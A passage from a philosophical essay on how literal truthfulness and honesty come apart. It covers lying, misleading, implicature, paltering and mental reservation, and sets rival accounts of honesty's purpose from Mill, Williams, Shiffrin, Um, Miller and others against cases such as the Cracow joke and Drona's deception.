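# Literal Truthfulness and the Purposes of Honesty

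## How telling the truth and being honest can come apart

Honesty is the virtue of dealing truthfully with other people. Most people first learn it as a rule against saying what they believe to be false. The strict form of this rule, literal truthfulness, forbids ever asserting a sentence one believes to be literally false. People value the rule because it helps hearers learn things they could not have found out alone and lets people rely on one another's word. Many would add that following it shows hearers respect. Philosophers disagree about which of these purposes of honesty is basic. Following the rule ordinarily serves these purposes, but a speaker can deceive someone using only true sentences, or leave someone better informed by saying something false.

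An old joke illustrates the difference between telling the truth and being honest. Two Jews meet in a train at a station in Galicia, and one asks the other where he is going. "To Cracow," he answers. The first man indignantly calls him a liar. By saying Cracow, he wants people to think he is going to Lemberg, but he really is going to Cracow, so why lie about it? Freud (1905), in *Der Witz und seine Beziehung zum Unbewußten*, his study of jokes, put the story in a separate class, the sceptical joke, because it attacks the certainty of our knowledge. He thought it raised a serious problem: whether a person speaks the truth by describing things as they are without considering how the hearer will take the words. Freud wondered whether that was only "Jesuitical truth", and whether real truthfulness meant having regard for the hearer and giving him an exact picture of what the speaker has in mind.

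We don't know what the traveller in the joke intended. He may simply have answered the question, or he may have told the truth because he expected not to be believed, which would be a double bluff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a version of the joke with Pinsk and Minsk in place of the two Galician cities. It concludes that a double bluff is not a lie, since the speaker believes what he states, but that it is deception if it works. If the traveller was attempting a double bluff, it failed, because the hearer ends up with the right belief, although he still feels wronged.

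### Asserting, lying and misleading

To assert something is to present it as true and invite the hearer to rely on it. An actor who says on stage that he has been murdered makes a statement but doesn't invite the audience to rely on it. Charles Fried took the invitation to be an implicit promise that the statement is true, so a liar makes a promise and breaks it at once. Andreas Stokke treats an assertion as a proposal that speaker and hearer take what was said for granted in the rest of their conversation. The two analyses give the same result for ordinary lies.

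On the traditional definition, a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes is false, even if it turns out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is hiding. He names the cemetery, believing the man is with his cousins, but by bad luck the man is in the cemetery. Ibbieta lied by this definition, though his sentence was true and he deceived nobody about the hiding place.

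That traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, also requires the speaker to intend the other person to believe the false statement. Several philosophers now reject this condition. Thomas Carson gives the counterexample of a student who tells the dean that he did not cheat because he knows the dean punishes only students who confess. The student does not expect the dean to believe him and may even enjoy the thought that the dean knows. Carson calls this a lie because the student has vouched for a falsehood. His critics reply that nobody can vouch for something to a hearer who already knows it to be false. *Lying and Deception* (Fallis 2010) considers whether the traditional definition, even if it misses some lies, may still capture the kind that mainly interests philosophers. A speaker who says something false without wanting anyone to believe it has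 lied only if the condition is dropped, so we cannot decide whether he did anything wrong just by asking whether he lied.

Lying also differs from deceiving, because a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but an attempt to deceive succeeds only if someone is taken in. Much deception involves no lie at all. To mislead, as the word is used here, is to cause or try to cause a false belief without asserting anything one believes false. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the linguists Coleman and Kay. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him last night. Some philosophers would call her answer a lie, though most distinguish misleading from lying. Philosophers also disagree about whether misleading is morally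 any better than lying.

### How true sentences carry more than they state

Mary's answer works because hearers infer more than a speaker literally says. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the standard account of how they do this. Grice treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which each party expects the other's contributions to suit its purpose. He divides this expectation into maxims, which require a speaker to give as much information as the exchange needs, to avoid saying anything he believes is false or lacks evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear.

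An implicature is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of his words. The hearer works it out by assuming that the speaker is following these maxims, or at least the cooperative spirit behind them. If the words alone do not fit that assumption, the hearer looks for a belief the speaker might hold that would make them fit. The speaker expects the hearer to be able to do this. John asked Mary whether she had seen Valentino, and she replied with medical news. Her reply is relevant if she is explaining why she has not seen him, so John concludes that she has not.

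Grice's best-known example, in *Logic and Conversation*, is a reference letter from a teacher whose pupil has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader can assume that the teacher is willing to cooperate, since he wrote the letter, and that he knows the pupil's ability, since he taught him. The teacher also knows that the reader wants more information than this. The reader therefore infers that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to write it down. Every sentence in the letter is true, and the reader learns the teacher's real opinion although no sentence states it.

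Suppose instead that the teacher thinks the pupil is brilliant and wants to keep him from leaving. If he sent the same letter, each sentence would be as true as before, but the hiring committee would come away with a false belief about his opinion. Checking whether the sentences were true would therefore not show whether the letter was honest.

In both versions, the reader can notice how little the letter says. Grice also described a speaker who breaks a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously" and so is liable to mislead. A teacher would do this by praising the quality of a pupil's essays without mentioning that the pupil had copied them, since the reader would have no sign that anything was missing.

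Grice thought the maxim against saying what one believes false was unusual among his maxims. He granted that breaking it draws harsher criticism than rambling does, and that the other maxims perhaps apply only once a speaker satisfies this one. But he still listed it as one of several maxims that serve the purposes of conversation, which makes literal truthfulness a means to those purposes.

### A rule and what it is for

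Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives a way to describe the problems such a means can cause. On his account, a rule is a generalisation that serves a background justification and nearly always fits it imperfectly. The law sets the driving age at sixteen because it wants responsible drivers, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and plenty of adults do not. A restaurant's rule against dogs, presumably there so that customers can eat in peace, excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear. Schauer calls a rule over-inclusive when it forbids what does no harm to its purpose, and under-inclusive when it permits what defeats that purpose.

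When a rule doesn't fit its purpose, people can respond in three ways. They may treat it as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever it stops serving that purpose. They may treat it as "entrenched", Schauer's word for a rule that people have reason to obey even when obeying it produces the wrong result. Or they may decide case by case, counting the value of having a rule as one consideration. Schauer regarded these responses as points on a continuum, and much of the disagreement about honesty is about which point to choose.

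If we assume for now that the purpose of the rule "never say what you believe false" is to give hearers true beliefs, the rule is under-inclusive, because it permits Mary's answer to John. It is also over-inclusive, because it forbids some sentences that serve that purpose. For example, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that Madam is not at home, while she sits upstairs. Both of them know the formula, so the visitor correctly learns that she does not wish to see him now, but a literal reading of the rule forbids the sentence. The example depends on this shared understanding. If the visitor did not know the custom and the servant meant him to believe that the house was empty, the servant would be lying.

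Schauer remarked that exempting a guide dog from a "no dogs" rule seems a smaller assertion of authority than extending the rule to bears, though he warned that this appearance can deceive. With honesty, there is some reason to worry more about the exemptions. Someone who extends the rule against lying to cover misleading asks more of himself, whereas someone who makes an exception permits himself to lie, often when he stands to gain, and the person who might object does not know that anything has happened.

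Schauer himself limited this analysis to rules that rest on a further justification, and he did not dispute the view that ultimate moral rules are different. If asserting a believed falsehood is wrong in itself, whatever its effect on the hearer, then the rule against it has no further justification to fit well or badly. Someone who holds that view can accept everything said about guide dogs and still think the servant must not tell the falsehood.

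### Three explanations of an acceptable falsehood

Most people do accept some falsehoods. They often agree that a speaker was right to say something false and disagree, without noticing, about why.

One explanation is that he told no lie, because his false words lacked something that a lie requires. This fits the servant, who used a euphemism that the visitor could decode. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius extended this reasoning much further. He argued that a lie, in the strict sense, violates the hearer's right to judge freely, so a speaker cannot lie to someone who lacks that right or has given it up. He thought that a man who comforts a sick friend with a false belief tells no lie, because the friend would consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two objections to such definitions. The first is that they are too narrow, since it seems obvious that one can lie to a would-be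 murderer, whether or not doing so is permissible. The second is that they are too lax, since they excuse by definition conduct that people would otherwise have to defend.

A different explanation is that the speaker broke the rule because the purposes of honesty required it, which can be called a departure for honesty's sake. The clearest case is a speaker who knows that his hearer distrusts him and says something false so that the hearer will believe the truth. A simpler companion on the train to Cracow might believe the opposite of whatever he is told. If Cracow and Lemberg are the only possible destinations, the traveller can inform him that he is going to Cracow only by saying "Lemberg".

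The remaining explanation is an override, in which some other value outweighed honesty. People usually give this explanation when they defend lying to the Gestapo about where a Jew is hiding. The speaker wants his questioner to believe something false, and the justification is that the lie could save a life.

All three explanations can apply to the same falsehood. Suppose a farmer knows that the bridge on the valley road has collapsed. A neighbour who distrusts him, and reliably believes the opposite of what he says, asks whether the bridge is sound. The farmer says that it is, so the neighbour concludes that it is down, takes the hill road and gets home safely. On the traditional definition, the farmer did not lie, because he did not intend the neighbour to believe his statement. On the wider definition, he lied, but one might say that saving a life outweighed the lie. Or one might say that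 he acted honestly, because only a false answer would lead the neighbour to believe the truth.

The explanations imply the same judgment of this farmer but different judgments of one who tells the literal truth. Suppose he answers that the bridge has collapsed, knowing that the neighbour will not believe it, and watches him drive off down the valley. If only an override could have justified the false answer, this farmer was honest but callous. If honesty itself called for the false answer, he was also dishonest, even though what he said was true. The no-lie explanation implies neither judgment, because it shows only that the false answer would not have been a lie and gives no reason to choose it.

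The explanations again give different results when the stakes are lower. If the neighbour asks only whether the village shop is open, saving a life can no longer justify saying something literally false. But the farmer has as much reason as before to depart from the literal truth, since the neighbour will still get the facts wrong if he hears it. If the farmer instead steers him away from the broken bridge by convincing him that bandits are waiting on the valley road, the neighbour survives because of a false belief, and anyone defending the farmer has to appeal to the value of the neighbour's life.

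Two difficulties could undermine this division. Schauer pointed out that the justification behind a rule usually has a deeper justification behind it. People want true beliefs about bridges largely because they want to stay alive. Someone who judges directly by that further good can no longer separate departures from overrides, because both become judgements about what is best, all things considered. The distinction survives only for someone who stops at the purposes that belong to honesty. The second difficulty is deciding what those purposes are. The farmer's false answer served honesty if its purpose is to give people true beliefs, but may have harmed it if its purpose is to sustain trust, because the neighbour will eventually hear about the bridge and find his low opinion of the farmer's word confirmed. On that second view, an honest farmer with enough time would have fetched someone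 the neighbour believed.

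## What honesty is for

The farmer who told his distrustful neighbour that the broken bridge was sound acted honestly only if his false answer served the purpose of honesty, and philosophers disagree about what that purpose is. Some think it is to maintain people's trust in one another's word, some to respect the hearer's rights, and others to serve the truth itself. An ordinary selfish lie is wrong on all of these views, but they differ on harder cases, such as a speaker who misleads with true sentences or a hearer who wants the truth in order to kill someone.

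### Trust in what people say

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), judged conduct by its effect on human happiness, so he had to explain what is wrong with a lie that does some good. He admitted that lying would often get someone past an awkward moment. But he thought a lie also weakens the speaker's feeling for truthfulness and damages "the trustworthiness of human assertion", on which social well-being mainly depends. A lie usually benefits a few people but harms everyone who relies on other people's word. Mill thought even an unintentional falsehood does some damage to this trust.

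Mill still allowed a person to lie to keep information from a criminal, or bad news from someone dangerously ill, if hiding the fact would prevent a great and undeserved harm and only a denial would hide it. He wanted people to acknowledge these exceptions and, if possible, define their limits, so that they would weaken general reliance on people's word as little as possible. These exceptions are overrides, because the lie still slightly undermines honesty's purpose, but some other good outweighs the loss.

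A lie that nobody will ever discover is harder for Mill to condemn, because it cannot weaken anyone's trust, and someone who lies once to a dying stranger may not be forming a habit. Trust is also not always worth protecting, since people trust skilled swindlers too. People need speakers who deserve their trust.

Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), asked what makes a speaker trustworthy. He imagined a simple society whose members need to pool what they know, because each can sometimes learn things that the others cannot. Someone who has climbed a tree, for instance, can see an animal coming before his companions on the ground do. They benefit only if he looks carefully and tells them what he believes. Williams called these two dispositions Accuracy and Sincerity. If the lookout is careless, his companions may end up as badly informed as if he had lied.

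The lookout may sometimes benefit from keeping a discovery to himself. Williams argued that truthfulness could not serve its purpose if people valued it only for its usefulness, since each of them would then deceive whenever it was to their advantage. They have to regard being trustworthy as good in itself. This gives Williams a better answer to the undiscovered lie than Mill had, because people cannot safely rely on someone who tells the truth only when others might catch him lying.

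Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, includes betrayal of trust in the definition of lying. A liar is intentionally untruthful and also makes "an insincere invocation of trust" by asking his hearer to trust him while telling her something he does not believe. On this view, he wrongs her when he speaks, whether or not she ever finds out.

*Honest Behavior* (Cooper, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on honesty in organisations, reports a finding by Wallace and Levine that bears on Mill's remark about unintentional falsehoods. People heard that government leaders had given the public false information about the success of a new health technology. They penalised the leaders less, and trusted them more, if they thought the leaders had believed the information rather than lied. An honest mistake therefore seems to reduce trust in a speaker less than a lie does, although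 someone who is often mistaken is still a poor source of information.

### Access to other people's minds

Seana Shiffrin, in *Speech Matters* (2014), starts from the fact that nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly. A wince may show that someone is in pain, but to learn why she turned down an invitation or what she thinks of a plan, other people need her to tell them sincerely. Shiffrin argues that people cannot cooperate, treat one another properly or develop their own thinking without this access to each other's minds. Sincere speech is the channel for it, and a liar corrupts that channel by presenting as his belief something he does not believe.

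Williams's lookout was useful because he reported facts about the world. On Shiffrin's account, a hearer first learns what the speaker believes. If a passenger misreads the timetable and says that the train leaves at six, the hearer still learns what the passenger believes, so the communication has worked even though the hearer is now wrong about the train.

Shiffrin also distinguishes the wrong of lying from that of deceiving. Carson's student misuses the channel when he tells the dean that he did not cheat, even though he expects nobody to believe him. When John asks Mary about Valentino, she answers with true news of Valentino's illness, so she asserts nothing that she does not believe. Shiffrin can still criticise her for deceiving John, but on other grounds. Shiffrin's account of honesty's purpose supports a rule about what people assert more directly than the other accounts do.

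One may doubt that sincere speech serves its purpose whenever the speaker avoids lying. John wanted to know what Mary knew about her week, and she chose her answer to keep him from finding out. If the point of sincere speech is to let people know each other's minds, she seems to have worked against it. A defender of Shiffrin can reply that John could still ask directly whether Mary had seen Valentino and rely on her answer, whereas a further question would not help him if she were willing to lie.

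Shiffrin also holds that some settings, such as fiction, suspend the presumption of truthfulness, so nobody has to take false sentences in them as sincere. She uses the same idea to explain why one may say something false to a murderer about his victim.

### A right not to be deceived

In *Honesty*, Sungwoo Um uses an example to examine what an honest person cares about. Mola asks his friend Anya which city is the capital of Chile. Anya could easily say something false, but she tells him it is Santiago. The answer will not benefit Mola, so she is not protecting his welfare, and if she only wanted to show off her geography, her answer would not express the virtue of honesty. Um attributes her honesty to respect for Mola's right not to be deceived.

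Um derives this right from people's interest in being in touch with reality. Sometimes they need the facts to run their own lives, and sometimes they are just curious. Other people don't have to satisfy all of this interest, but they must not interfere with it by deceiving them, at least without good reason. The right also varies with the speaker and the subject. Alicia has a right not to be deceived by her husband Bruno about whether he has been unfaithful, but a stranger may have no such right against him.

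A right not to be deceived usually requires less of a speaker than a right to know. Um thinks that a medical researcher can leave out some information without deceiving a participant, even if the participant has a separate right to learn about the risks. A post on the Blog of the APA (2024) about the right not to be deceived in research on human subjects describes researchers who did more than omit information. Stanley Milgram, in his obedience experiment, hid from participants that the button they pressed gave nobody a shock. In some clinical trials, researchers mislead participants about a drug's side effects or their chance of receiving a placebo.

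Silence can be deceptive too. Um discusses a case from P. Quinn White in which Claudia has cancer and does not tell her wife, Sally. Claudia has said nothing false, but Sally could reasonably expect to hear about a serious illness, so she will take the silence as a sign that Claudia is well. Um concludes that Claudia has failed to respect Sally's right not to be deceived. This seems correct, but that right alone does not explain why the silence is wrong. A colleague whom Claudia did not tell would have no complaint, because Claudia owes her wife an openness that she does not owe a colleague.

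Um also holds that people can forfeit the right. A murderer who asks where his intended victim is has forfeited it on that subject because he means to use the answer to kill, so lying to him is not dishonest. Kindness does not cancel the right. Suppose Jim hears of Wayne's plan to assault Julie and tells her when she asks, purely because he cares about her safety. Um regards this as an act of benevolence, since Jim would have lied just as readily if a lie had protected her better. If Jim were honest, he would count Julie's right as a reason against lying to her, even for her own good. He might still decide that her safety mattered more, but he would then be overriding a right she had done nothing to forfeit.

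### The facts as the speaker sees them

Christian Miller's *Honesty: The Philosophy and Psychology of a Neglected Virtue* (2021) defines honesty mainly by what an honest person does not do. Such a person is reliably disposed "to not intentionally distort the facts as the agent sees them", and has good motives for this. Much of the definition's appeal is its breadth. Cheating, stealing and breaking promises count as dishonest in everyday speech, and Miller wants one account of what they share with lying. A cashier who deliberately hands back too little change, for example, misrepresents what the customer is due without saying a word.

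Misleading also fits the definition. Mary has a date with Valentino and then gives John a picture of the week that omits it, so she distorts the facts as she sees them. Dougherty (2024) explains in *Honesty and the Truth* that Miller calls the virtue of telling the truth "truthfulness" and the virtue of not misleading "forthrightness". For Miller, literal truthfulness can therefore be only part of honesty.

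The definition concerns the facts "as the agent sees them", so sincere mistakes do not count as dishonest. The passenger who misread the timetable did not distort anything he took to be a fact. But the definition does not settle what honesty is for, because Miller accepts several good motives for being honest, including care for others and fairness. Um objects that this makes honesty hard to tell apart from those other virtues.

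### Getting the truth across

The person the passenger spoke to still misses her train, and Dougherty thinks this matters to an account of honesty. He accepts something like Miller's definition as the minimum for being honest, but argues that ideal honesty requires more.

He begins by comparing honest acts to beliefs. To believe something is to try to get it right, so a false belief is still a belief but fails to achieve the aim of believing. Similarly, an honest act requires an intention to express the truth. If an aim is part of what makes something the kind of thing it is, then the best examples of that kind achieve the aim. An ideal honest act therefore expresses something true, and the passenger's answer about the train was honest but not ideally so.

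Dougherty considers the objection that an honest speaker aims only to express what he believes. He replies that believing something is believing it to be true, so a speaker can't intend to express a belief without intending to express a truth. Even if someone says only that he believes his friend Frida is innocent, he is trying to say something true about his own mind.

That reply shows what the speaker is trying to do, but not yet why his success should count towards his honesty. If two passengers each copy a departure time from an official board with the same care, and one of the boards is faulty, it seems unfair to call one passenger less honest than the other. Dougherty handles cases like this by distinguishing complete honesty from ideal honesty. A speaker is completely honest if he is as honest as he can be with his present abilities, and both passengers may be. Dougherty compares this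 to a person who avoids unhealthy food by staying outside the shop. Her self-control is complete but not ideal, because someone with ideal self-control could go in and still resist.

Dougherty also argues that people care about honesty because they want to learn about the world from others, not just what others think. This is close to Williams's reason for pairing Sincerity with Accuracy. This purpose gives speakers reason to check their facts and to choose words their hearers will understand correctly.

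In a footnote, Dougherty allows that a speaker can sometimes be honest in saying something he believes false, but only if his words implicitly express another truth. The servant who says that Madam is not at home meets this condition, since the visitor understands that she does not want to see him. The farmer may not, because his neighbour forms a true belief about the bridge only by rejecting what the farmer expressed. The farmer's trick would be honest if causing true beliefs were enough, but not if honesty requires a speaker to express the truth.

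### Seeking the truth, speaking it and being understood

Psychologists and economists have mostly studied honesty by giving people a chance to lie for money, for example by misreporting the roll of a die. Cooper and colleagues count more than 500 such experiments and argue that these experiments leave out much of what honesty involves. Their own review covered 169 empirical articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 15 journals in management, applied psychology and business ethics. Of these, 123 dealt with whether people gave accurate or false reports. Only 21 dealt with whether speakers conveyed information in a way others could understand, and 11 with how speakers formed their beliefs.

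Cooper and colleagues propose that fully honest behaviour has three parts. Truth-seeking means looking for accurate information, evaluating it and changing one's beliefs to fit. Belief-speaking means reporting those beliefs truthfully. Fostering understanding means communicating so that the hearer can form an accurate picture. Le and Chopik (2025), who discuss policy for personal relationships, healthcare and online life in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, similarly describe honesty as a process of sharing the truth and helping others understand it.

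A chief executive who reports poor earnings accurately, but so cheerfully that shareholders think the company is healthy, says what she believes but fails to foster understanding. Cooper and colleagues don't consider this honest. They also don't think honesty requires people to reveal everything. A negotiator can openly decline to state the lowest price she would accept without being dishonest, but inventing a rival offer would be dishonest.

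On this account, honesty depends on results as well as intentions. Cooper and colleagues would rate a well-meaning speaker who often leaves people confused as less honest than one who makes himself understood. They acknowledge that most research finds that people judge honesty mainly by intentions. They also say that forming beliefs negligently is dishonest, which is harsher than Dougherty's view that a sincere mistake merely falls short of the ideal.

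The review cannot settle that disagreement, because its counts show only which topics researchers chose to study under the name of honesty. The claim that honesty includes all three parts rests on argument. Hearers also contribute to misunderstandings. If a patient ignores his doctor's clear explanation, it would be strange to think the doctor less honest. It is more plausible that an honest speaker must make a reasonable effort to inform herself and to be clear. If she does, she may have done all that honesty requires, even if its purpose is not achieved.

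### Is deception wrong in itself?

Most objectionable deceptions are also wrong for some other reason. A swindler lies to take people's money. In one of Um's examples, Olivia wants her son Ed to become a lawyer, so she tells him that the deadline for an acting audition has passed. She deprives him of a choice that was his to make. A sceptic might say that every objectionable deception is like this, and that once we have counted the theft, the control or the betrayal, the dishonesty adds no further wrong.

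Pallikkathayil (2019), in *The Truth About Deception*, starts by observing that the prohibition on lying seems very strict and the prohibition on other deception looser. She argues that truth is important because people have an interest in it as agents, that is, as people who choose what to do. She thinks we should treat that interest as a source of reasons, much as we treat other people's goals, and she calls this the duty of "doxastic concern" ("doxastic" means "related to belief"). In her example, someone whose friend will soon visit Italy has a reason to mention how good the gelato is there. Even if the friend wasn't looking for gelato, she now knows about something else she could choose to do.

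This duty covers much more than deception, since it also gives people reason to volunteer information. Deceiving someone neglects her interest in the truth, and leaving her ignorant can do so too. Duties to care about other people's goals usually leave some freedom about when and how much to help. If misleading is wrong because it violates a duty of this kind, that may explain why it seems easier to excuse than lying. This view is also slightly closer to the sceptic's position, because the wrong of deceiving would come from a more general duty to care about what other people need to know.

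Um agrees that this interest matters but denies that all of honesty rests on it. He says a woman may have a right not to be deceived about her bank balance even if she doesn't intend to do anything with the money. But Pallikkathayil's duty covers information that might lead someone to adopt new goals, and a bank balance could easily do that, so this is not a strong counterexample. A better one is a man in his last hour who asks how a novel ends. The answer can't affect anything he will do, but it still seems wrong to make up an ending. If so, people have some claim against deception that does not depend on their plans. A sceptic can reply that making up an ending is only unkind, but it seems wrong even if the man would like the false ending more than the real one.

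Suppose the farmer lies about whether the village shop is open because his neighbour will then believe the truth. On the sceptic's view, he has a reason to speak falsely because it helps with an errand, but that reason has nothing to do with honesty. We would then describe his lie as a case where another reason overrides honesty, rather than as a departure from literal truth for honesty's sake.

A deeper basis for honesty is not enough to establish that conclusion. Um is open to the idea that honesty is a branch of justice, but points out that we would still need to distinguish it from the other branches. The sceptic's argument also would not affect every account equally, because Mill's concern for general trust and Shiffrin's concern for the channel of communication do not depend on each deception being wrong in itself. Those reasons for honesty would remain, but Shiffrin's mostly supports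 the rule against asserting what one believes false, so it gives little help to someone who wants to break that rule for the sake of honesty.

### Four cases compared

The table below applies each account to four cases. The misleading truth is Mary's answer to John. In the rounded figure, an organiser who counted 783 people at a meeting tells a friend that eight hundred came, and the friend takes this as an approximation. The lie to a murderer conceals where his intended victim is. In the comforting lie, a friend assures a dangerously ill man that he will recover, although she believes that he won't. Some authors do not discuss all four cases, and where a case is missing, the table gives the verdict that best fits the author's account.

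Rounding a figure can be compatible with every account of what honesty is for, although a strict reading of literal truthfulness forbids it. Telling the sick man a comforting lie goes against honesty on every account, at least where the truth matters to him, so anyone defending the lie has to appeal to some other value. The accounts differ on whether lying to the murderer undermines honesty's purpose. If it doesn't, no other value has to outweigh honesty to justify the lie.

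| What honesty is for | Misleading truth | Rounded figure | Lie to a murderer | Comforting lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in what people say | Defeated, since hearers also rely on what a speaker implies | Served, if hearers expect rounding | Defeated slightly, but saving a life outweighs the damage | Defeated, though Mill might excuse it to prevent great harm |
| A channel between minds | Not defeated, though the deception may be wrong on other grounds | Served | Not defeated, because the presumption of truthfulness is suspended | Defeated |
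| Respect for a right not to be deceived | Defeated | Served | Not defeated, because the murderer has forfeited the right | Defeated, though kindness may outweigh the right |
| Not distorting the facts as one sees them | Defeated | Served, if what counts is the picture conveyed and not the exact words | Defeated, though another value may justify it | Defeated |
| Getting the truth across | Defeated | Served, because the words convey an approximate truth | Defeated, though an honest person need not intend to tell everyone the truth | Defeated |
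| Seeking the truth, speaking it and fostering understanding | Defeated, because the hearer misunderstands | Served, if the hearer's picture is accurate enough | Defeated | Defeated |
| Concern for people's interest in truth as agents | Defeated | Served, if the hearer needs nothing more exact | Probably not defeated, since a plan to murder gives nobody a reason to help | Defeated, if the truth could affect what the sick man chooses to do |

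## True statements that deceive

Mary told John truthfully about Valentino's illness and left him with a false belief about her week. She was literally truthful, but on most accounts of what honesty is for, she defeated its purpose. Actively using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering.

### How a true answer misleads

Suppose a man is selling a used car. Twice in the past year it would not start and needed a mechanic both times. A buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems. The seller replies that it drives very smoothly and that last week it started without trouble at five below zero. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) used this exchange in an experiment on negotiation.

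Everything in the reply is true, but the buyer assumes that the seller is trying to answer his question. An account of one cold morning would answer it only if the car had no history of trouble, since a cooperative seller would have mentioned any breakdowns he knew about. The buyer therefore concludes that there were none, as the seller intended when he chose his facts. If the buyer complains after the first breakdown, the seller can say that he never claimed the car was faultless and that the buyer misunderstood him.

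Silence is a less dependable way to deceive than paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. As Rogers and colleagues point out, silence deceives only if the hearer already has the wrong idea or fails to ask, whereas a palterer can supply the wrong idea himself. Their best-known example is Bill Clinton's reply in January 1998, when a television interviewer asked about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton said that "there is not a sexual relationship", which was true in the present tense because the relationship had ended months earlier.

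Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, give milder examples from their own lives. One of them makes furniture, and when a friend admires a shop-bought desk in his office and he says "thank you", the friend leaves thinking he built it. The other plays tournament bridge and could mention reaching the finals of a world championship without adding that a tenth of the pairs did. Schauer and Zeckhauser do not count every inflated phrase as a palter. Most people know how little "prestigious" means in a property advertisement, so the word deceives hardly anyone.

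### Kant's luggage

A person can also deceive others without saying anything. In lectures on ethics that survive in his students' notes, Immanuel Kant imagined packing his luggage to make people think he was leaving on a journey. He denied that misleading them this way would be a lie, because he had never undertaken to tell them what he had in mind and they had no right to demand it. He also mentioned the financier John Law, who kept building until everyone was sure he would stay, and then left.

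These onlookers have a weaker complaint than the car buyer. They drew their own conclusion from watching a man pack, whereas the buyer asked a question and was offered a statement as the answer. The packing fools people only while they don't realise that the man is doing it for them to see. The seller openly directs his answer at the buyer, who relies on it for that reason.

In 1794 King Frederick William II of Prussia reprimanded Kant for his writings on religion, and Kant promised, "as Your Majesty's most loyal subject", to say nothing more about religion in public. After the king died, Kant returned to the topic and explained in print that he had chosen the phrase so that the promise would bind him only during that king's lifetime. The king presumably thought the promise had no end date. This is harder to defend than Kant's example of packing luggage so that people will think he is leaving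 on a journey, because Kant was addressing the king and inviting him to rely on the words.

### Mental reservation

Catholic theologians argued for centuries about wording that is true but misleading. Augustine had taught that every lie is a sin, even one that saves a life, so a theologian who accepted this could not defend a lie by its good cause and had to show that the words were not a lie. Confessors needed such an argument because they may never reveal what they hear in confession, and refusing to answer can itself give a penitent away. Catholics in England also needed one, where a law of 1585 made it treason for a priest ordained abroad to be in the country and a felony to shelter one.

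The older solution was equivocation, the use of words with two meanings. Raymond of Peñafort, a thirteenth-century expert in church law, suggested that someone hiding a fugitive could say *non est hic*. A pursuer would hear "he is not here", but the Latin can also mean "he does not eat here". In a treatise of about 1598, the English Jesuit Henry Garnet described a householder who says that a stranger "lyeth not in my house", meaning that the stranger tells no lies there. The puns are absurd, but both meanings exist in the language, so a suspicious official could ask which one the speaker intended.

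When a speaker finishes a sentence silently, the official questioning him doesn't know there is more to ask about. Martín de Azpilcueta, a Spanish church lawyer writing in 1584, held that a statement could be partly spoken and partly thought, and that it was true if the two parts together were true. In his main case, a man tells a woman that he takes her as his wife, but doesn't mean it, and a judge later asks whether he said those words. According to Azpilcueta, the man may answer that he did not say them, and add in his mind "with the intention of marrying her". God hears the whole sentence, including the part hidden from the judge. At the trial of the Jesuit Robert Southwell in 1595, Anne Bellamy testified that he had taught her to swear that she had seen no priest, while thinking to herself that she had seen none with the intention of telling anyone.

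Blaise Pascal ridiculed the doctrine of mental reservation in the ninth of his *Provincial Letters* (1656). A Jesuit tells the narrator that a man may swear he has not done something he did, if he silently means that he did not do it on a certain day, or before he was born. For people who find this difficult, the Jesuit recommends saying aloud "I swear that I have not done it" and adding "today" under one's breath. The narrator replies that this is telling the truth in a whisper and a lie out loud.

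In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned sixty-five lax moral propositions. One claimed that a man who swears he did not do something he did neither lies nor commits perjury if he silently adds words that make the statement true. Later Catholic writers called this strict mental reservation and rejected it, but they continued to defend "wide" mental reservation, where the hearer can infer the missing words from the circumstances. For example, a servant may say that Madam is not at home, and a priest may say he knows nothing about a crime, since people understand that he would never repeat a confession.

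A speaker can make any sentence true by silently completing it in his head. A bank robber can say that he did not rob the bank and think "on Christmas Day". If someone asks whether he is holding anything back, he can say no and complete that answer too. He may claim to have kept the letter of the rule against lying, because he counts the thought as part of the sentence. But his hearers get only the spoken part, and they learn nothing from it, since he would say the same words whether or not he had robbed the bank. A speaker who asserts something invites his hearers to rely on it, but this denial gives them nothing to rely on. If everyone spoke like this, denials would be worthless, including the robber's.

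In the *Mahabharata*, the Sanskrit epic, a speaker says the whole truth aloud but makes sure that his listener misses part of it. Yudhishthira is at war with an army commanded by his old teacher Drona, and his side cannot defeat Drona while he holds his weapons. Yudhishthira's brother kills an elephant named Ashwatthama, which is also the name of Drona's son, and shouts that Ashwatthama is dead. Drona doubts the news, so he asks Yudhishthira, who is famous for never lying. Yudhishthira says clearly that Ashwatthama is dead and then mutters "the elephant" too indistinctly for Drona to catch. Drona lays down his weapons, and an enemy beheads him.

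Yudhishthira's words were more defensible than those of Pascal's swearer, since what he said aloud was true of an elephant. But he knew Drona was asking about his son, so one could argue that he asserted the son's death and therefore lied. The poets gave him little credit for muttering "elephant". His chariot, which had always floated slightly above the ground, sinks to the earth when he speaks. At the end of the epic he reaches heaven alive, but he has to see hell for a while because he deceived Drona.

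John Henry Newman discussed these methods in his *Apologia pro Vita Sua* (1864), which he wrote after Charles Kingsley accused the Catholic clergy of not valuing truth for its own sake. Newman called the House of Commons the greatest school of evasion. He also told a story about the fourth-century bishop Athanasius, who was escaping along the Nile and turned his boat round to meet the emperor's men pursuing him. They asked whether his crew had seen Athanasius, and on his orders the crew answered that he was close by. Newman said he could imagine thinking it permissible to lie in an extreme case, but never to equivocate. He had a point, because someone who tells an outright lie at least knows that he has broken the rule and needs an excuse.

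### Is misleading better than lying?

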